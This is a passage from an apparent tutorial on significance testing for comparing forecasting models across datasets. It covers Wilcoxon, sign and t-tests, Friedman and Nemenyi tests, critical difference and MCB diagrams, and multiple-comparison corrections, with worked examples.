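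A model's rank sum is the number of pairs of datasets in which it is ahead when we average the two differences, counting each dataset paired with itself. Ten datasets give 55 such pairs, and A is ahead in 47 of them. For instance, B's win on dataset 5 is larger than A's wins on datasets 1, 2, 6, 8 and 10, so B is ahead when dataset 5 is paired with any of those.

With more than about 25 datasets, the usual method is to calculate

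z = (T − N(N + 1)/4) ÷ √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24)

and reject the null hypothesis if z is below −1.96. This approximation is risky with few datasets. For the example it gives a p-value of 0.047, but some software adds a small adjustment known as a continuity correction, which raises it to 0.053. The same data are then significant or not depending on a software setting, so the exact calculation is preferable.

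Demšar divides the ranks of zero differences evenly between the two models, while most software drops zero differences, as Wilcoxon recommended. Rounding scores to one or two decimals produces many zeros and ties, which reduces the test's power.

*DPAL* (2026), which proposes a training objective for adapting financial forecasting models to new data, shows how to prepare results for this test. It runs five models at three horizons on each of eight datasets, then averages the logarithm of the error ratio over the 15 runs on each dataset. This gives the test eight observations instead of 120. All eight averages favour the new objective, so one rank sum is 0 and the other is 36. The one-sided p-value, which counts only results in the predicted direction, is 1/256, or 0.0039. The two-sided p-value would be twice that. When every dataset favours the same model, the sizes of the differences don't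 affect the p-value, so the sign test gives the same result.

### Why the three tests disagree

The same ten differences have given three p-values:

| Test | What it measures | Result for A against B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Average gap | 0.042 (t = 2.42) | 0.039 |
| Wilcoxon | Wins weighted by the rank of their size | 47 against 8 | 0.049 |
| Sign test | Number of wins | 8 of 10 | 0.109 |

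The sign test counts every win equally. The Wilcoxon test gives little weight to B's win on dataset 3, because the gap there is the smallest in the table, and this is enough to bring its p-value below 5%. If B's two wins had come with the largest gaps, the sign test would still give 0.109, but the Wilcoxon p-value would be 0.43.

The sign test also gives evidence in favour of A, only weaker, so it does not count against A. The t-test and Wilcoxon results are fragile. If A had scored 1.07 instead of 1.05 on dataset 5, their p-values would have been 0.063 and 0.064 respectively.

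The researcher has to either choose the test before seeing the results or report all three, because picking the smallest of three p-values raises the false positive rate above 5%. *The Statistical Significance of the Inclusion of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, reports all three test statistics side by side for each baseline model and its extended version.

The tests measure different things even when the sample is large. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, compared TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model from Google, with five classical methods. They simulated 200 test series for each combination of nine known processes and four lengths. They report average errors alongside Wilcoxon tests, and warn that the two can disagree when errors are skewed, for example with intermittent demand, where sales are zero in most periods.

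### Demšar's case against the t-test

Demšar calls the t-test "usually conceptually inappropriate and statistically unsafe" for comparisons across datasets. His conceptual objection is the commensurability problem described in the first section. The Wilcoxon test also requires commensurability, but only enough for a larger gap to count for more than a smaller one.

Researchers can reduce this problem by testing ratios of errors instead of differences. Demšar doubts that taking logs of the ratios helps much and suggests dividing each difference by the average of the two scores. For forecasting errors, though, ratios have a practical advantage on datasets with a single series, because the denominator of MASE cancels out and the result doesn't depend on the naive forecast's past performance. In the example, B's error is on average 6% higher than A's. The t-test on the log ratios gives a p-value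 of 0.031. The Wilcoxon test gives 0.039 because ratios put the ten gaps in a slightly different order.

With fewer than about 30 datasets, the t-test requires the differences between the two models' scores to be normally distributed, but they may not be. Researchers cannot reliably check this, because tests such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rarely detect departures from normality in samples this small.

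Outliers are also a problem for the t-test, because a larger advantage on one dataset can make the result less significant. Suppose A had scored 0.30 instead of 0.60 on dataset 4. Its average advantage over B would rise from 0.042 to 0.072, but the standard deviation of the differences would more than double. As a result, t would fall from 2.42 to 1.74 and the p-value would rise to 0.117, so the difference would no longer be significant. The Wilcoxon p-value would stay at 0.049, because dataset 4 already had the largest gap.

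Real outliers can be much larger. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), a study of how pretrained forecasting models perform on recent data, describes a series of Danish hydroelectric output that was nearly constant, so the denominator of MASE was close to zero. That series, one of 47 in the electricity group, raised the average MASE of two neural networks to around a million. The comparison by ranks led to the same conclusion with and without that series.

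### When the differences are not symmetric

The Wilcoxon test assumes that if the models are equal, the differences are symmetric around zero, so a gap of any given size is as likely to favour one model as the other. Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and colleagues (2016) state in their tutorial *Time for a Change* that the test is miscalibrated when this assumption fails. They add that strict use would require testing for symmetry first, but that researchers, themselves included, do not do this in practice.

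Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, argues that the test's assumption of symmetric differences makes it worse than the t-test. His field is information retrieval, where researchers compare search systems over a set of search topics, much as forecasters compare models over datasets. He reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that only about half mention the symmetry assumption. Many recommend the Wilcoxon test whenever the data are not normal, although skewness, the most visible departure from normality, violates that assumption. The t-test only needs the average difference to be roughly normally distributed, and this approximation improves as the sample grows.

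Urbano then simulated pairs of systems with the same average score but skewed score differences, and counted how often each test wrongly declared a difference at the 5% level. He took the skewness from real comparisons of search systems. The table shows the false-positive rates for the median skewness and for a level that only about one comparison in ten exceeds.

| Sample size | t-test, median skewness | Wilcoxon, median skewness | t-test, high skewness | Wilcoxon, high skewness |
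|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6% | 0% | 8.7% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 6.1% | 5.8% | 14.1% |
| 500 | 5.1% | 15.6% | 5.1% | 75.7% |

The Wilcoxon test gets worse with more data, because it detects the asymmetry with growing certainty. (With five observations it can never reach a p-value below 5%, so it has no false positives.)

Suppose model X has an error about 0.02 lower than model Y on 80% of datasets and about 0.08 higher on the remaining 20%, so their average errors are equal. With ten datasets, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value above 0.4. With a hundred datasets in the same proportions, the p-value is about 1% in favour of X. Urbano would call this a false positive, because his null hypothesis is that the averages are equal. A company that pays for every unit of error should agree with him, but someone who wants to know which model usually wins would call the result correct.

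His objection is strongest when each series is a row of the table, as in studies that test thousands of series. For benchmarks with 10 to 30 datasets, there is less evidence for it, because he simulated no sample sizes between 5 and 50. At 50 observations and median skewness, the two tests differed by only one percentage point. Some evidence from forecasting also suggests that the t-test is safer than Demšar feared. In Sikder and Pillutla's simulations of GIFT-Eval, which has 28 sources, a t-test on one average per source had a false-positive rate close to 5%.

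At these sample sizes, either test is defensible if the researcher chooses it in advance and also reports the average gap. Resistance to outliers like the Danish series is a better reason to choose the Wilcoxon test than the common argument that scores are skewed. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* makes that argument, preferring the Wilcoxon test to the t-test because MASE is strongly skewed across series. Skewed scores do not rule out the t-test, which uses only the differences between the models. If the differences are skewed too, they violate the Wilcoxon test's assumption of symmetry.

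### Demšar's experiment

Demšar compared the tests on real data. He ran seven classifiers on 40 datasets, which gave 21 pairs of classifiers. For each pair, he drew ten datasets a thousand times, with the deliberate bias described earlier, and applied every test to every draw. He then counted how often each test found a significant difference. He also calculated how often two draws would lead to the same verdict. These are the averages over the 21 pairs, at the strength of selection for which he printed full results:

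| Test | Draws with a significant difference | Agreement between two draws |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon | 63% | 71% |
| Paired t-test | 36% | 75% |
| t-test on relative differences | 35% | 74% |
| Sign test | 31% | 69% |

The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis more often than the t-test for all 21 pairs. In theory, the t-test has slightly more power when the differences are normally distributed, so Demšar concluded that machine learning results often violate the t-test's assumptions. He recommends the Wilcoxon test unless there are many datasets or good reason to expect normally distributed differences, and considers the sign test too weak for general use.

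The experiment does not show that the additional rejections were correct, because Demšar used real classifiers and did not know which were truly better. He argues that the right answer depends on what kind of difference the researcher wants to measure. Skewed differences could explain part of the gap between the tests, since they may count as evidence in the Wilcoxon test even when the averages are equal.

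The agreement figures show that the result of a single comparison on ten datasets can depend heavily on which datasets are drawn. When the decision-tree program C4.5 with default settings was compared with the same program with one setting tuned, the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in 521 of the 1,000 draws, so two researchers with different draws would have reached the same verdict only half the time. With the t-test, they would have agreed 74% of the time, but mainly because it found a significant difference in only 154 draws, and a test that never finds a difference has perfect agreement.

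Even these figures are probably too optimistic. Two random samples of ten from the same 40 datasets share 2.5 datasets on average, whereas two research groups may share none. Demšar's advice to use many datasets therefore matters most when the p-value is close to the threshold.

### Counting only significant wins

Some researchers test the two models on each dataset separately, counting a win only if the difference is significant and a draw otherwise. *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (2026) compares pretrained forecasting models this way. It runs t-tests across random seeds for every dataset and horizon, and records a draw if the leading models do not differ significantly.

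This practice is meant to exclude wins that are due to chance. Demšar objects that a p-value above 5% does not show that a win was due to chance. In his example, one model wins all thousand comparisons, but none of the wins is significant. If the models were equal, the probability of this would be about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>, yet the tally counts it as a draw. The tally also depends on computing time, because running more seeds makes the same small gap significant and turns a draw into a win.

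In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes, a simple classifier, with a refinement called AODE on 54 datasets. AODE was significantly better on 19 and never significantly worse, so counting only significant differences gives it 19 wins and 35 draws. But AODE was also ahead on 25 of those 35 datasets, behind on eight and exactly tied on two. A sign test on these 33 wins and losses alone gives a p-value of 0.5%, so the results counted as draws would be significant evidence on their own.

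## Testing several models at once: Friedman, Nemenyi and the critical difference diagram

Comparing all four models in the example table, rather than just A and B, requires testing six pairs. If the models were equally good, testing each pair separately at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 20% of the time. To avoid this, Demšar recommends running the Friedman test first, and a post-hoc test only if the Friedman test rejects the hypothesis that the models are equal.

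### Ranking the models

Both steps use only the models' ranks on each dataset, with 1 for the lowest error.

| Dataset | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean rank | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

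A model's mean rank is one plus the average number of models that beat it on a dataset. Over ten datasets, B beat A twice, and C and D beat it once each, so A's mean rank is 1 + 4/10 = 1.4. Open Forecasting's *Accuracy of forecasting methods*, a tutorial with code, describes tests on mean ranks as comparisons of the models' median errors. This is only roughly right, because ranks depend on which models had lower errors on each dataset, not on each model's median error.

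### The Friedman test

If the models were equally good, every order of the four would be equally likely on each dataset, and all mean ranks would be close to 2.5. The Friedman test measures how far they are from that value:

χ² = 12N ÷ (k(k + 1)) × sum of (R<sub>j</sub> − (k + 1)/2)²

R<sub>j</sub> is the mean rank of model j, N is the number of datasets and k is the number of models. In the example, the four deviations from the average rank of 2.5 are −1.1, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.1, and their squares add up to 2.5. The factor in front is 120 ÷ 20 = 6, so χ² is 6 × 2.5 = 15.0. The highest possible value is N(k − 1) = 30, which would require the models to rank in the same order on all ten datasets.

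Under the null hypothesis, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom and exceeds 7.81 in 5% of cases. The observed value of 15.0 has a p-value of 0.002. Demšar's rule of thumb is that the approximation is good with more than ten datasets and more than five models. For smaller experiments, he refers to exact tables.

In 1980, Iman and Davenport showed that this version is too conservative, meaning that it rejects the null hypothesis less often than it should. They proposed a correction:

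F = (N − 1)χ² ÷ (N(k − 1) − χ²)

The denominator is the maximum possible χ² minus the observed χ², so F compares how consistently the models are ranked across datasets with how much their rankings still vary. In the example, F = 9 × 15 ÷ (30 − 15) = 9.0. The 5% threshold is 2.96, from the F distribution with k − 1 = 3 and (k − 1)(N − 1) = 27 degrees of freedom. Both versions of the test reject the null hypothesis here, but they can give different results in borderline cases. For a table of this size, a χ² of 7.5 would be significant only with the correction.

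The result shows that the four models are not all equally good, but it does not identify the models that differ.

### Why Demšar preferred ranks to ANOVA

The classical way to compare several models is repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), which uses the scores themselves. It splits the variation in the scores into differences between models, differences between datasets and a remainder, and tests whether the differences between models are large compared with the remainder. If they are, Tukey's test compares each pair of models, using the same standard error for every pair.

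Demšar objects that ANOVA assumes normally distributed scores, though he considers this a minor problem unless the distribution clearly has two peaks. He gives more weight to its assumption of sphericity, which roughly means that the variance of the score difference across datasets is the same for every pair of models.

The example table violates sphericity. The gap between A and D has a standard deviation of 0.137 across the datasets, compared with 0.055 for the gap between A and B. ANOVA uses a pooled standard error of 0.031 for every pair, but the standard error is 0.017 for A and B alone and 0.043 for A and D alone. The test is therefore too strict when comparing A with B and too lenient when comparing A with D. ANOVA rejects equality in the example, with F = 12.4. Tukey's test then requires a gap of about 0.085 in average MASE, which separates D from each of the other models but not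 A from B or C.

Friedman's test and ANOVA usually agree about whether any difference exists. Demšar cites a comparison that Friedman published in 1940, covering 56 independent problems. At the 5% level, the two tests agreed on 50 of them. Of the other six, Friedman's test alone found a difference in four, and ANOVA alone in two.

Demšar also compared the tests in his experiment with seven classifiers, again drawing ten of the 40 datasets a thousand times. When the classifiers performed similarly, the Friedman test rejected equality more often than ANOVA. This advantage disappeared as he biased the selection of datasets to make the differences larger. Among the post-hoc tests, the rank-based Nemenyi test found differences between classifiers more often than Tukey's test, although its advantage was not always as convincing as the Wilcoxon test's over the t-test. The extra rejections may not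 all be correct. Results from two draws of datasets also agreed somewhat less often than when he compared two classifiers, so he considers it even more important to use many datasets when comparing several.

His preference for the Friedman test is therefore partly practical. The test is easy to calculate, and its mean ranks summarise overall performance without averaging scores that may not be comparable.

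### Which models differ: the critical difference

The Nemenyi test declares two models different if the gap between their mean ranks is at least the critical difference:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) ÷ (6N))

The square root is the standard error of the gap between two models' average ranks. If all orderings of the models are equally likely, the gap between two models' ranks on one dataset has variance k(k + 1)/6, and averaging over N independent datasets divides this by N. In the example, the standard error is √(20/60) = 0.577.

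The multiplier q adjusts for the number of pairs compared. For two models it is 1.960, the value used for a single test. For four models it is 2.569, because the largest of the six gaps exceeds 2.569 standard errors in 5% of cases when all four models are equal. The critical difference is 2.569 × 0.577 = 1.48.

| Pair | Gap in mean rank | At least 1.48? |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 2.2 | Yes |
| A and C | 1.3 | No |
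| B and D | 1.3 | No |
| A and B | 0.9 | No |
| C and D | 0.9 | No |
| B and C | 0.4 | No |

Only models A and D differ significantly. Model A has the lowest average error and the best mean rank, but the test does not show that it is better than the second or third model. Raising the significance level to 10% lowers the critical difference to 1.32 but makes no other pair significant.

The Wilcoxon test in the previous section found a significant difference between A and B on the same scores (p = 0.049). That test covered a single comparison planned in advance and used the sizes of the gaps, whereas the Nemenyi test corrects for six comparisons and ignores the sizes.

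The table below gives q at the 5% level and the critical difference for two numbers of datasets.

| Models | q | CD with 10 datasets | CD with 30 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.960 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2.343 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.569 | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 2.850 | 2.38 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 3.031 | 3.32 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 3.164 | 4.28 | 2.47 |

With many models and few datasets, even a model that almost always ranks first may not be significantly better than most of the others. *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets* (Abu-Shaira and Shi, 2025) compares eight regression models that learn from data as it arrives, using eight datasets. The critical difference is 3.71, more than half of the largest possible gap in mean rank, which is 7. The best model has a mean rank of 1.25, so it came first on most of the datasets. The next two models both have a mean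 rank of 3.875, and the gap of 2.6 is not significant. By this test, the best model is significantly better than only three of the other seven.

Their paper also mistakenly gives 3.05 as the 5% threshold for the Friedman test. That is the 1% threshold, and the correct value is about 2.2. This is an easy mistake to make when reading F tables, but it doesn't change the result here because the statistic, 7.63, exceeds both thresholds.

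Sometimes the Friedman test rejects equality but the Nemenyi test finds no pair that differs. This happens in Demšar's worked example, which compares four versions of the decision-tree program C4.5 on 14 datasets: one with default settings, two with one setting tuned (m or cf) and one with both tuned. Their mean ranks are 3.143, 2.000, 2.893 and 1.964. The Friedman test gives F = 3.69 against a threshold of 2.85, so it rejects equality. But the largest gap between mean ranks is 1.18, below the Nemenyi critical difference of 1.25. We can therefore conclude only that some of the versions differ, not which ones. Demšar reports that the two tests disagreed in this way in only a few of the thousand draws in his experiment.

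The Nemenyi test compares every model with every other. Demšar recommends procedures such as Bonferroni–Dunn and Holm for comparing one model, chosen in advance, with each of the others. These procedures are less strict because they correct for fewer comparisons.

### Drawing and reading the diagram

Demšar introduced the critical difference diagram to show these results in little space. It places the models on an axis of mean ranks, shows the length of the critical difference above the axis, and uses horizontal bars to connect groups of models that do not differ significantly. For the example, it looks like this:

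```
|-----------------------------|  CD = 1.48

1                   2                   3                   4
+-------------------+-------------------+-------------------+
        |                 |       |                 |
        A                 B       C                 D
       1.4               2.3     2.7               3.6
        ===========================
                          ===========================
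```

A bar runs from each model to the furthest worse-ranked model that is less than one critical difference away. The diagram omits any bar that lies entirely within another. A's bar ends at C and B's ends at D. A and D are the only pair that no bar connects, so only they differ significantly. The best ranks are on the left here, but Demšar puts them on the right, so it helps to check the direction of the axis first.

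A bar means only that the test did not detect a difference between the models it connects, though it is commonly misread as proof that they are equally good. A bar connects B and D, yet B had the lower error on all ten datasets, and the sign test on that pair alone gives a p-value of 0.2%. The gap in their mean ranks is only 1.3 because B usually finished just one place ahead of D.

Methods joined by a bar in a critical difference diagram may turn out to differ significantly when more data is added. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares methods that attach uncertainty ranges to forecasts, using the Friedman test followed by the Conover test, which is usually less strict than the Nemenyi test. The three leading methods did not differ significantly at first, but a clear order emerged among them with more observations. If the extra observations were independent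 of the earlier ones, the methods were not equal, even though the first diagram showed no significant difference.

Readers can also misinterpret overlapping bars. In the example, B and C lie on both bars, so a reader may conclude that they belong to a leading group with A and also to a trailing group with D. Demšar calls this kind of conclusion "statistical nonsense", because a model cannot come from two different populations. His C4.5 example has the same problem at the 10% level, where the critical difference is 1.12. The default version is significantly worse than the version with m tuned and the version with both settings tuned, but the version with only cf tuned does not differ significantly from any of them. According to Demšar, the data are insufficient for a conclusion about that version. In the forecasting example, we can say that A is better than D, but not how B and C compare with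 either.

The horizontal distances in the diagram are also easy to misread, because they show differences in average rank, not in error. Two models can be one rank apart whether the better one's error is lower by 0.001 on every dataset or by 0.1.

The caption of a diagram with bars should name the post-hoc test, because the bars don't always come from the Nemenyi test. Other tests may not have a single critical difference that applies to all pairs. Demšar warned that diagrams for tests such as Holm's would need a different interval for each model and could easily become confusing.

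### What happens when rows are copies

In the second section, entering each dataset at four forecast horizons made A's advantage over B look significant in the sign test. The same copying affects the Friedman and Nemenyi tests. If the models rank in the same order at all four horizons, the table has 40 rows. The mean ranks are still 1.4, 2.3, 2.7 and 3.6, but N has quadrupled:

| | 10 datasets | Each dataset entered four times |
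|---|---|---|
| Friedman χ² | 15.0 | 60.0 |
| F | 9.0 | 39.0 |
| Critical difference | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Significant pairs | A–D | A–B, A–C, A–D, B–D, C–D |

The diagram now shows A as significantly better than every other model and D as significantly worse. Only B and C are still connected, although the researcher has added no new datasets. Entering each dataset r times divides the critical difference by √r, and every test in this section treats the copies as independent datasets.

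Averaging each model's scores over the horizons before ranking gives ten rows again.

Readers can check how many rows a published diagram used by solving the formula for N:

N = q² × k(k + 1) ÷ (6 × CD²)

With four models, a critical difference of 0.74 in the Nemenyi test at the 5% level implies that the ranks were averaged over about 40 cases. If the paper lists ten datasets, each one must have been counted four times.

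The mean ranks can also reveal the number of rows. *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* (2026) compares models on six datasets at several horizons and reports a mean rank of 2.18 for its best model. Six rows cannot produce this value, since the closest possible means are 2.17 (13 ÷ 6) and 2.25 (13.5 ÷ 6, which requires a tie). Each horizon was evidently counted as a separate row, so the paper's intervals are probably too narrow.

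*Predicting Default Probabilities for Stress Tests* (2022), a study of models for bank lending, describes the Nemenyi test as ranking models across datasets or across rounds of cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly split one dataset into training and test portions. Demšar considered using such rounds but decided against it because they share training data. Versions of the Friedman test that allow several observations per dataset require those observations to be independent, and he knew of no test that could account for the shared data.

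### Multiple comparisons with the best

Forecasters often present the same test as multiple comparisons with the best (MCB). They plot each model's mean rank with an interval extending half a critical difference on either side. Two intervals overlap exactly when the mean ranks differ by less than one critical difference, so the plot shows the same significant differences as Demšar's diagram. An MCB plot usually highlights the best model's interval so that readers can compare the others with it.

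| Model | Mean rank | Interval | Overlaps A's interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.66 to 2.14 | – |
| B | 2.3 | 1.56 to 3.04 | Yes |
| C | 2.7 | 1.96 to 3.44 | Yes |
| D | 3.6 | 2.86 to 4.34 | No |

A's interval begins at 0.66, although no mean rank can be below 1. The intervals are for comparing pairs of models, so they do not show the range of plausible values for each model's true mean rank.

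MCB plots often shade the best model's interval across the whole width of the figure. *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* (2024) describes methods outside the shaded region as significantly worse, but a method is significantly worse only if its entire interval lies outside. The mean ranks of B and C are outside A's interval, which ends at 2.14, but their intervals overlap it, so neither is significantly worse than A.

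The critical difference has to allow for all six pairs of models in the example, even if the researcher compares only the best model with the other three. This is because the researcher learns which model is best from the same data, and any of the four could have come first.

Some software uses a regression version called RMCB, which bases its intervals on Student's t distribution. An Open Forecasting article compares the two versions using four simulated methods on 100 series. With the Nemenyi test, method 2 was significantly worse than methods 1 and 3 but not method 4. With RMCB, it was significantly worse than all three. The article attributes RMCB's narrower intervals to a critical value that depends less on the number of methods, and recommends RMCB for larger samples. The additional significant difference therefore probably reflects a weaker correction for multiple comparisons, so results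 from the two versions are not interchangeable.

### MCB in the M competitions

Researchers who test the results of the M competitions, the contests that include M3 and M4, usually treat each time series as a row, which makes the critical difference tiny. With ten methods, it is 0.25 places for the 3,003 series of M3 and 0.04 for the 100,000 series of M4. Hewamalage and colleagues argue that this is not a problem, because small differences in such a large sample are reliable. That is true if the series are independent and the user wants to forecast more series of the same kind.

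The M3 retest by Koning and colleagues used MCB and also compared each method with the average of all methods. Hewamalage and colleagues consider the comparison with the average less useful, because it matters more which methods are as good as the best than which differ from a mediocre one. The retest also found a significant relationship among the accuracy measures. It did not confirm the advantage of combining methods, and this result is more informative than it would be with ten datasets, because a test on thousands of series should detect all but small differences in rank.

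The organisers' first report on the next contest, *The M4 Competition* (2018), lists findings based on averages and counts. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, and the winner, a hybrid of statistical and machine learning methods, had an error nearly 10% lower than the benchmark's. None of the six pure machine learning methods beat the benchmark.

*The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) applied MCB to M4 data to evaluate a method that selects and weights forecasting models according to the features of each series. On a measure of forecast interval quality, the weighted version ranked significantly better than the individual models and their simple average, except for 95% intervals on quarterly series, where it did not differ significantly from two established methods, automatic ARIMA and Theta. MCB therefore does not separate every pair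 of methods, even with a very large number of series.

In the 2020 M5 competition, teams forecast 42,840 series of daily sales at Walmart for the next 28 days. Prizes depended on an error measure that gave more weight to products with higher revenue. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) ranked the top 50 teams and the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing, on every series and applied MCB to the ranks.

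| Team | Place by weighted error | Improvement over benchmark | Place by mean rank (of 51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YJ_STU | 1 | 22.4% | 13 |
| Matthias | 2 | 21.3% | 48 |
| mf | 3 | 20.2% | 6 |
| monsaraida | 4 | 20.1% | 17 |
| Alan Lahoud | 5 | 20.1% | 29 |
| SHJ | 8 | 18.5% | 1 |
| Benchmark | – | – | 42 |

The teams in eighth, tenth and eleventh place had the best mean ranks, and the winner was significantly worse than the team in eighth. The runner-up had a worse mean rank than the benchmark, although its weighted error was 21.3% lower. The paper describes the prize winners as worse than SHJ, except for the third-placed team, mf. This exception seems to be a mistake, because the paper describes wyzJack_STU as significantly worse than SHJ, and mf's mean rank was worse than wyzJack_STU's.

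The two rankings weight the levels of aggregation differently. The weighted error gave equal weight to twelve levels, from the total sales of all stores to the sales of one product in one store. The three most detailed levels, all for individual products, make up a quarter of the weighted error but contain 99.6% of the series, so they almost entirely determine the mean ranks. Matthias was among the best teams for total sales but among the worst of the top 50 for individual products.

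Makridakis and colleagues conclude that the winning teams concentrated on expensive, fast-selling products because those products counted for more in the weighted error, and that the best method depends on the accuracy measure. The MCB result therefore does not show that the wrong team won. The weighted error suits a retailer who cares about revenue, while the mean ranks suit someone who wants the method that does best on a typical product.

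It is harder to judge whether the differences are significant. With 51 methods and 42,840 rows, the critical difference is only about 0.4 places, but the rows are strongly dependent. A product's sales in California are the sum of its sales in the four Californian stores, so the same sales figures appear in several rows. All series also come from one company and the same four weeks. M5 is therefore a single dataset if we count only independent sources, and its MCB plot gives almost no evidence about whether the same teams would lead at another retailer.

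## Correcting for the number of comparisons

The critical difference accounts for the number of models, but most tests do not. If a researcher runs a Wilcoxon test on every pair of models, each p-value is valid only for a single planned comparison, so the researcher has to correct the p-values before interpreting them together.

Ten models form 45 pairs. If the ten are equally good and the researcher tests every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs (45 × 0.05 = 2.25) will look significantly different on average. Statisticians call the probability of at least one such false positive the family-wise error rate. If the 45 tests were independent, this rate would be 1 − 0.95<sup>45</sup>, or about 90%. But each model appears in nine pairs, so a model that happens to do well on the chosen datasets looks good in all nine. This dependence lowers the rate to about 63%.

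### Bonferroni, Holm, Hochberg and Hommel

The usual corrections take a list of m p-values from any test, sort it, and compare the p-values with thresholds stricter than 5%.

| Procedure | What it declares significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Every p-value up to 0.05/m. |
| Holm | Start with the smallest p-value and compare it with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Stop at the first that is too large. All those before it are significant. |
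| Hochberg | Start with the largest p-value and compare it with 0.05, the next largest with 0.05/2, then 0.05/3, and so on. Stop at the first that is small enough. It and all smaller ones are significant. |
| Hommel | Find the largest j for which the j largest p-values, in ascending order, exceed 1/j, 2/j, ..., j/j of 0.05. Every p-value up to 0.05/j is significant. If there is no such j, all are. |

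Bonferroni's correction tests each of m comparisons at a threshold of 0.05/m. The probability of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, so it is at most m × 0.05/m = 5%. This holds however strongly the tests depend on one another. The Bonferroni–Dunn test applies the same correction to the differences in mean rank between one chosen model and each of the others.

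Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni's by correcting for fewer comparisons after it finds a difference. If it finds a difference for the pair with the smallest p-value and that difference is real, at most m − 1 of the m pairs can still consist of equally good models, so the next test needs a correction for only m − 1 comparisons. If the difference is not real, there is already a false positive, and further ones do not raise the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one. Holm's procedure needs no extra assumptions and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's. According to Demšar, the only advantage of the Bonferroni–Dunn test is that its results are easier to describe and draw, because a single critical difference applies to every comparison.

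Hochberg's procedure uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts with the largest p-value, and it can detect differences that Holm's misses. For p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, Holm's procedure compares 0.03 with 0.025 and stops, declaring neither significant, while Hochberg's compares 0.04 with 0.05 and declares both significant. Unlike Holm's, Hochberg's and Hommel's procedures rely on an inequality that holds for independent tests and for many positively correlated ones, but not for every kind of dependence, so they may exceed the 5% rate when it fails. Demšar considers the practical gain over Holm too small to justify Hommel's more complicated rule. *LSTM-MSNet* (2019), which proposes a neural network for series with several seasonal patterns, applies Hochberg's procedure after a Friedman test.

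All of these corrections reduce power. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates the effect for 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard. Bonferroni's correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, so detecting the same difference takes 2.11 times as many test questions. Ten of the pairs were two to five percentage points apart. The benchmark was too small to separate four of them without the correction and six with it.

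### All six pairs in the example table

The exact Wilcoxon test gives these p-values for the four models in the example:

| Pair | p-value | Holm's threshold | Adjusted p-value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.012 | Yes |
| A and C | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.020 | Yes |
| A and D | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.020 | Yes |
| A and B | 0.049 | 0.0167 | 0.146 | No |
| C and D | 0.055 | 0.0250 | 0.146 | No |
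| B and C | about 0.4 | 0.0500 | about 0.4 | No |

Holm's procedure stops at the comparison of A and B, because its p-value of 0.049 exceeds the threshold of 0.0167. The data show that A is better than C and D, and that B is better than D, but not that A is better than B. The Bonferroni, Hochberg and Hommel procedures give the same three significant differences.

An adjusted p-value is the smallest family-wise error rate at which the procedure would still declare the pair different, so readers can compare it directly with 0.05. *Timesynth* (2026), a framework for evaluating models of health signals, gives the steps for computing Holm's adjusted p-values. The researcher multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, capping each result at 1. If a result is lower than the one before it, the researcher raises it to match. In the example, the pair A and D would get 4 × 0.0039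 = 0.016, but the previous pair, A and C, has 0.020, so A and D also gets 0.020.

The Nemenyi test separated only A from D. The Wilcoxon tests, which compare one pair at a time, also separated A from C and B from D. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers increasingly use Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction to draw the bars in critical difference diagrams.

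With few datasets, using the exact Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction can make significance impossible. The smallest p-value the test can give for ten datasets is 2/1,024, or 0.00195. With ten models, the first threshold is 0.05/45, or 0.0011, so no pair could pass it even if one model beat another on every dataset. Finding a significant difference among ten models takes at least 11 datasets. Large benchmarks do not have this problem. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 27 methods for tabular data on 142 datasets, and 260 of the 351 pairs differ significantly after correction. It uses the Holm–Šidák version, whose thresholds are slightly looser than Holm's but do not control the error rate under every kind of dependence between the tests.

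### One model named in advance

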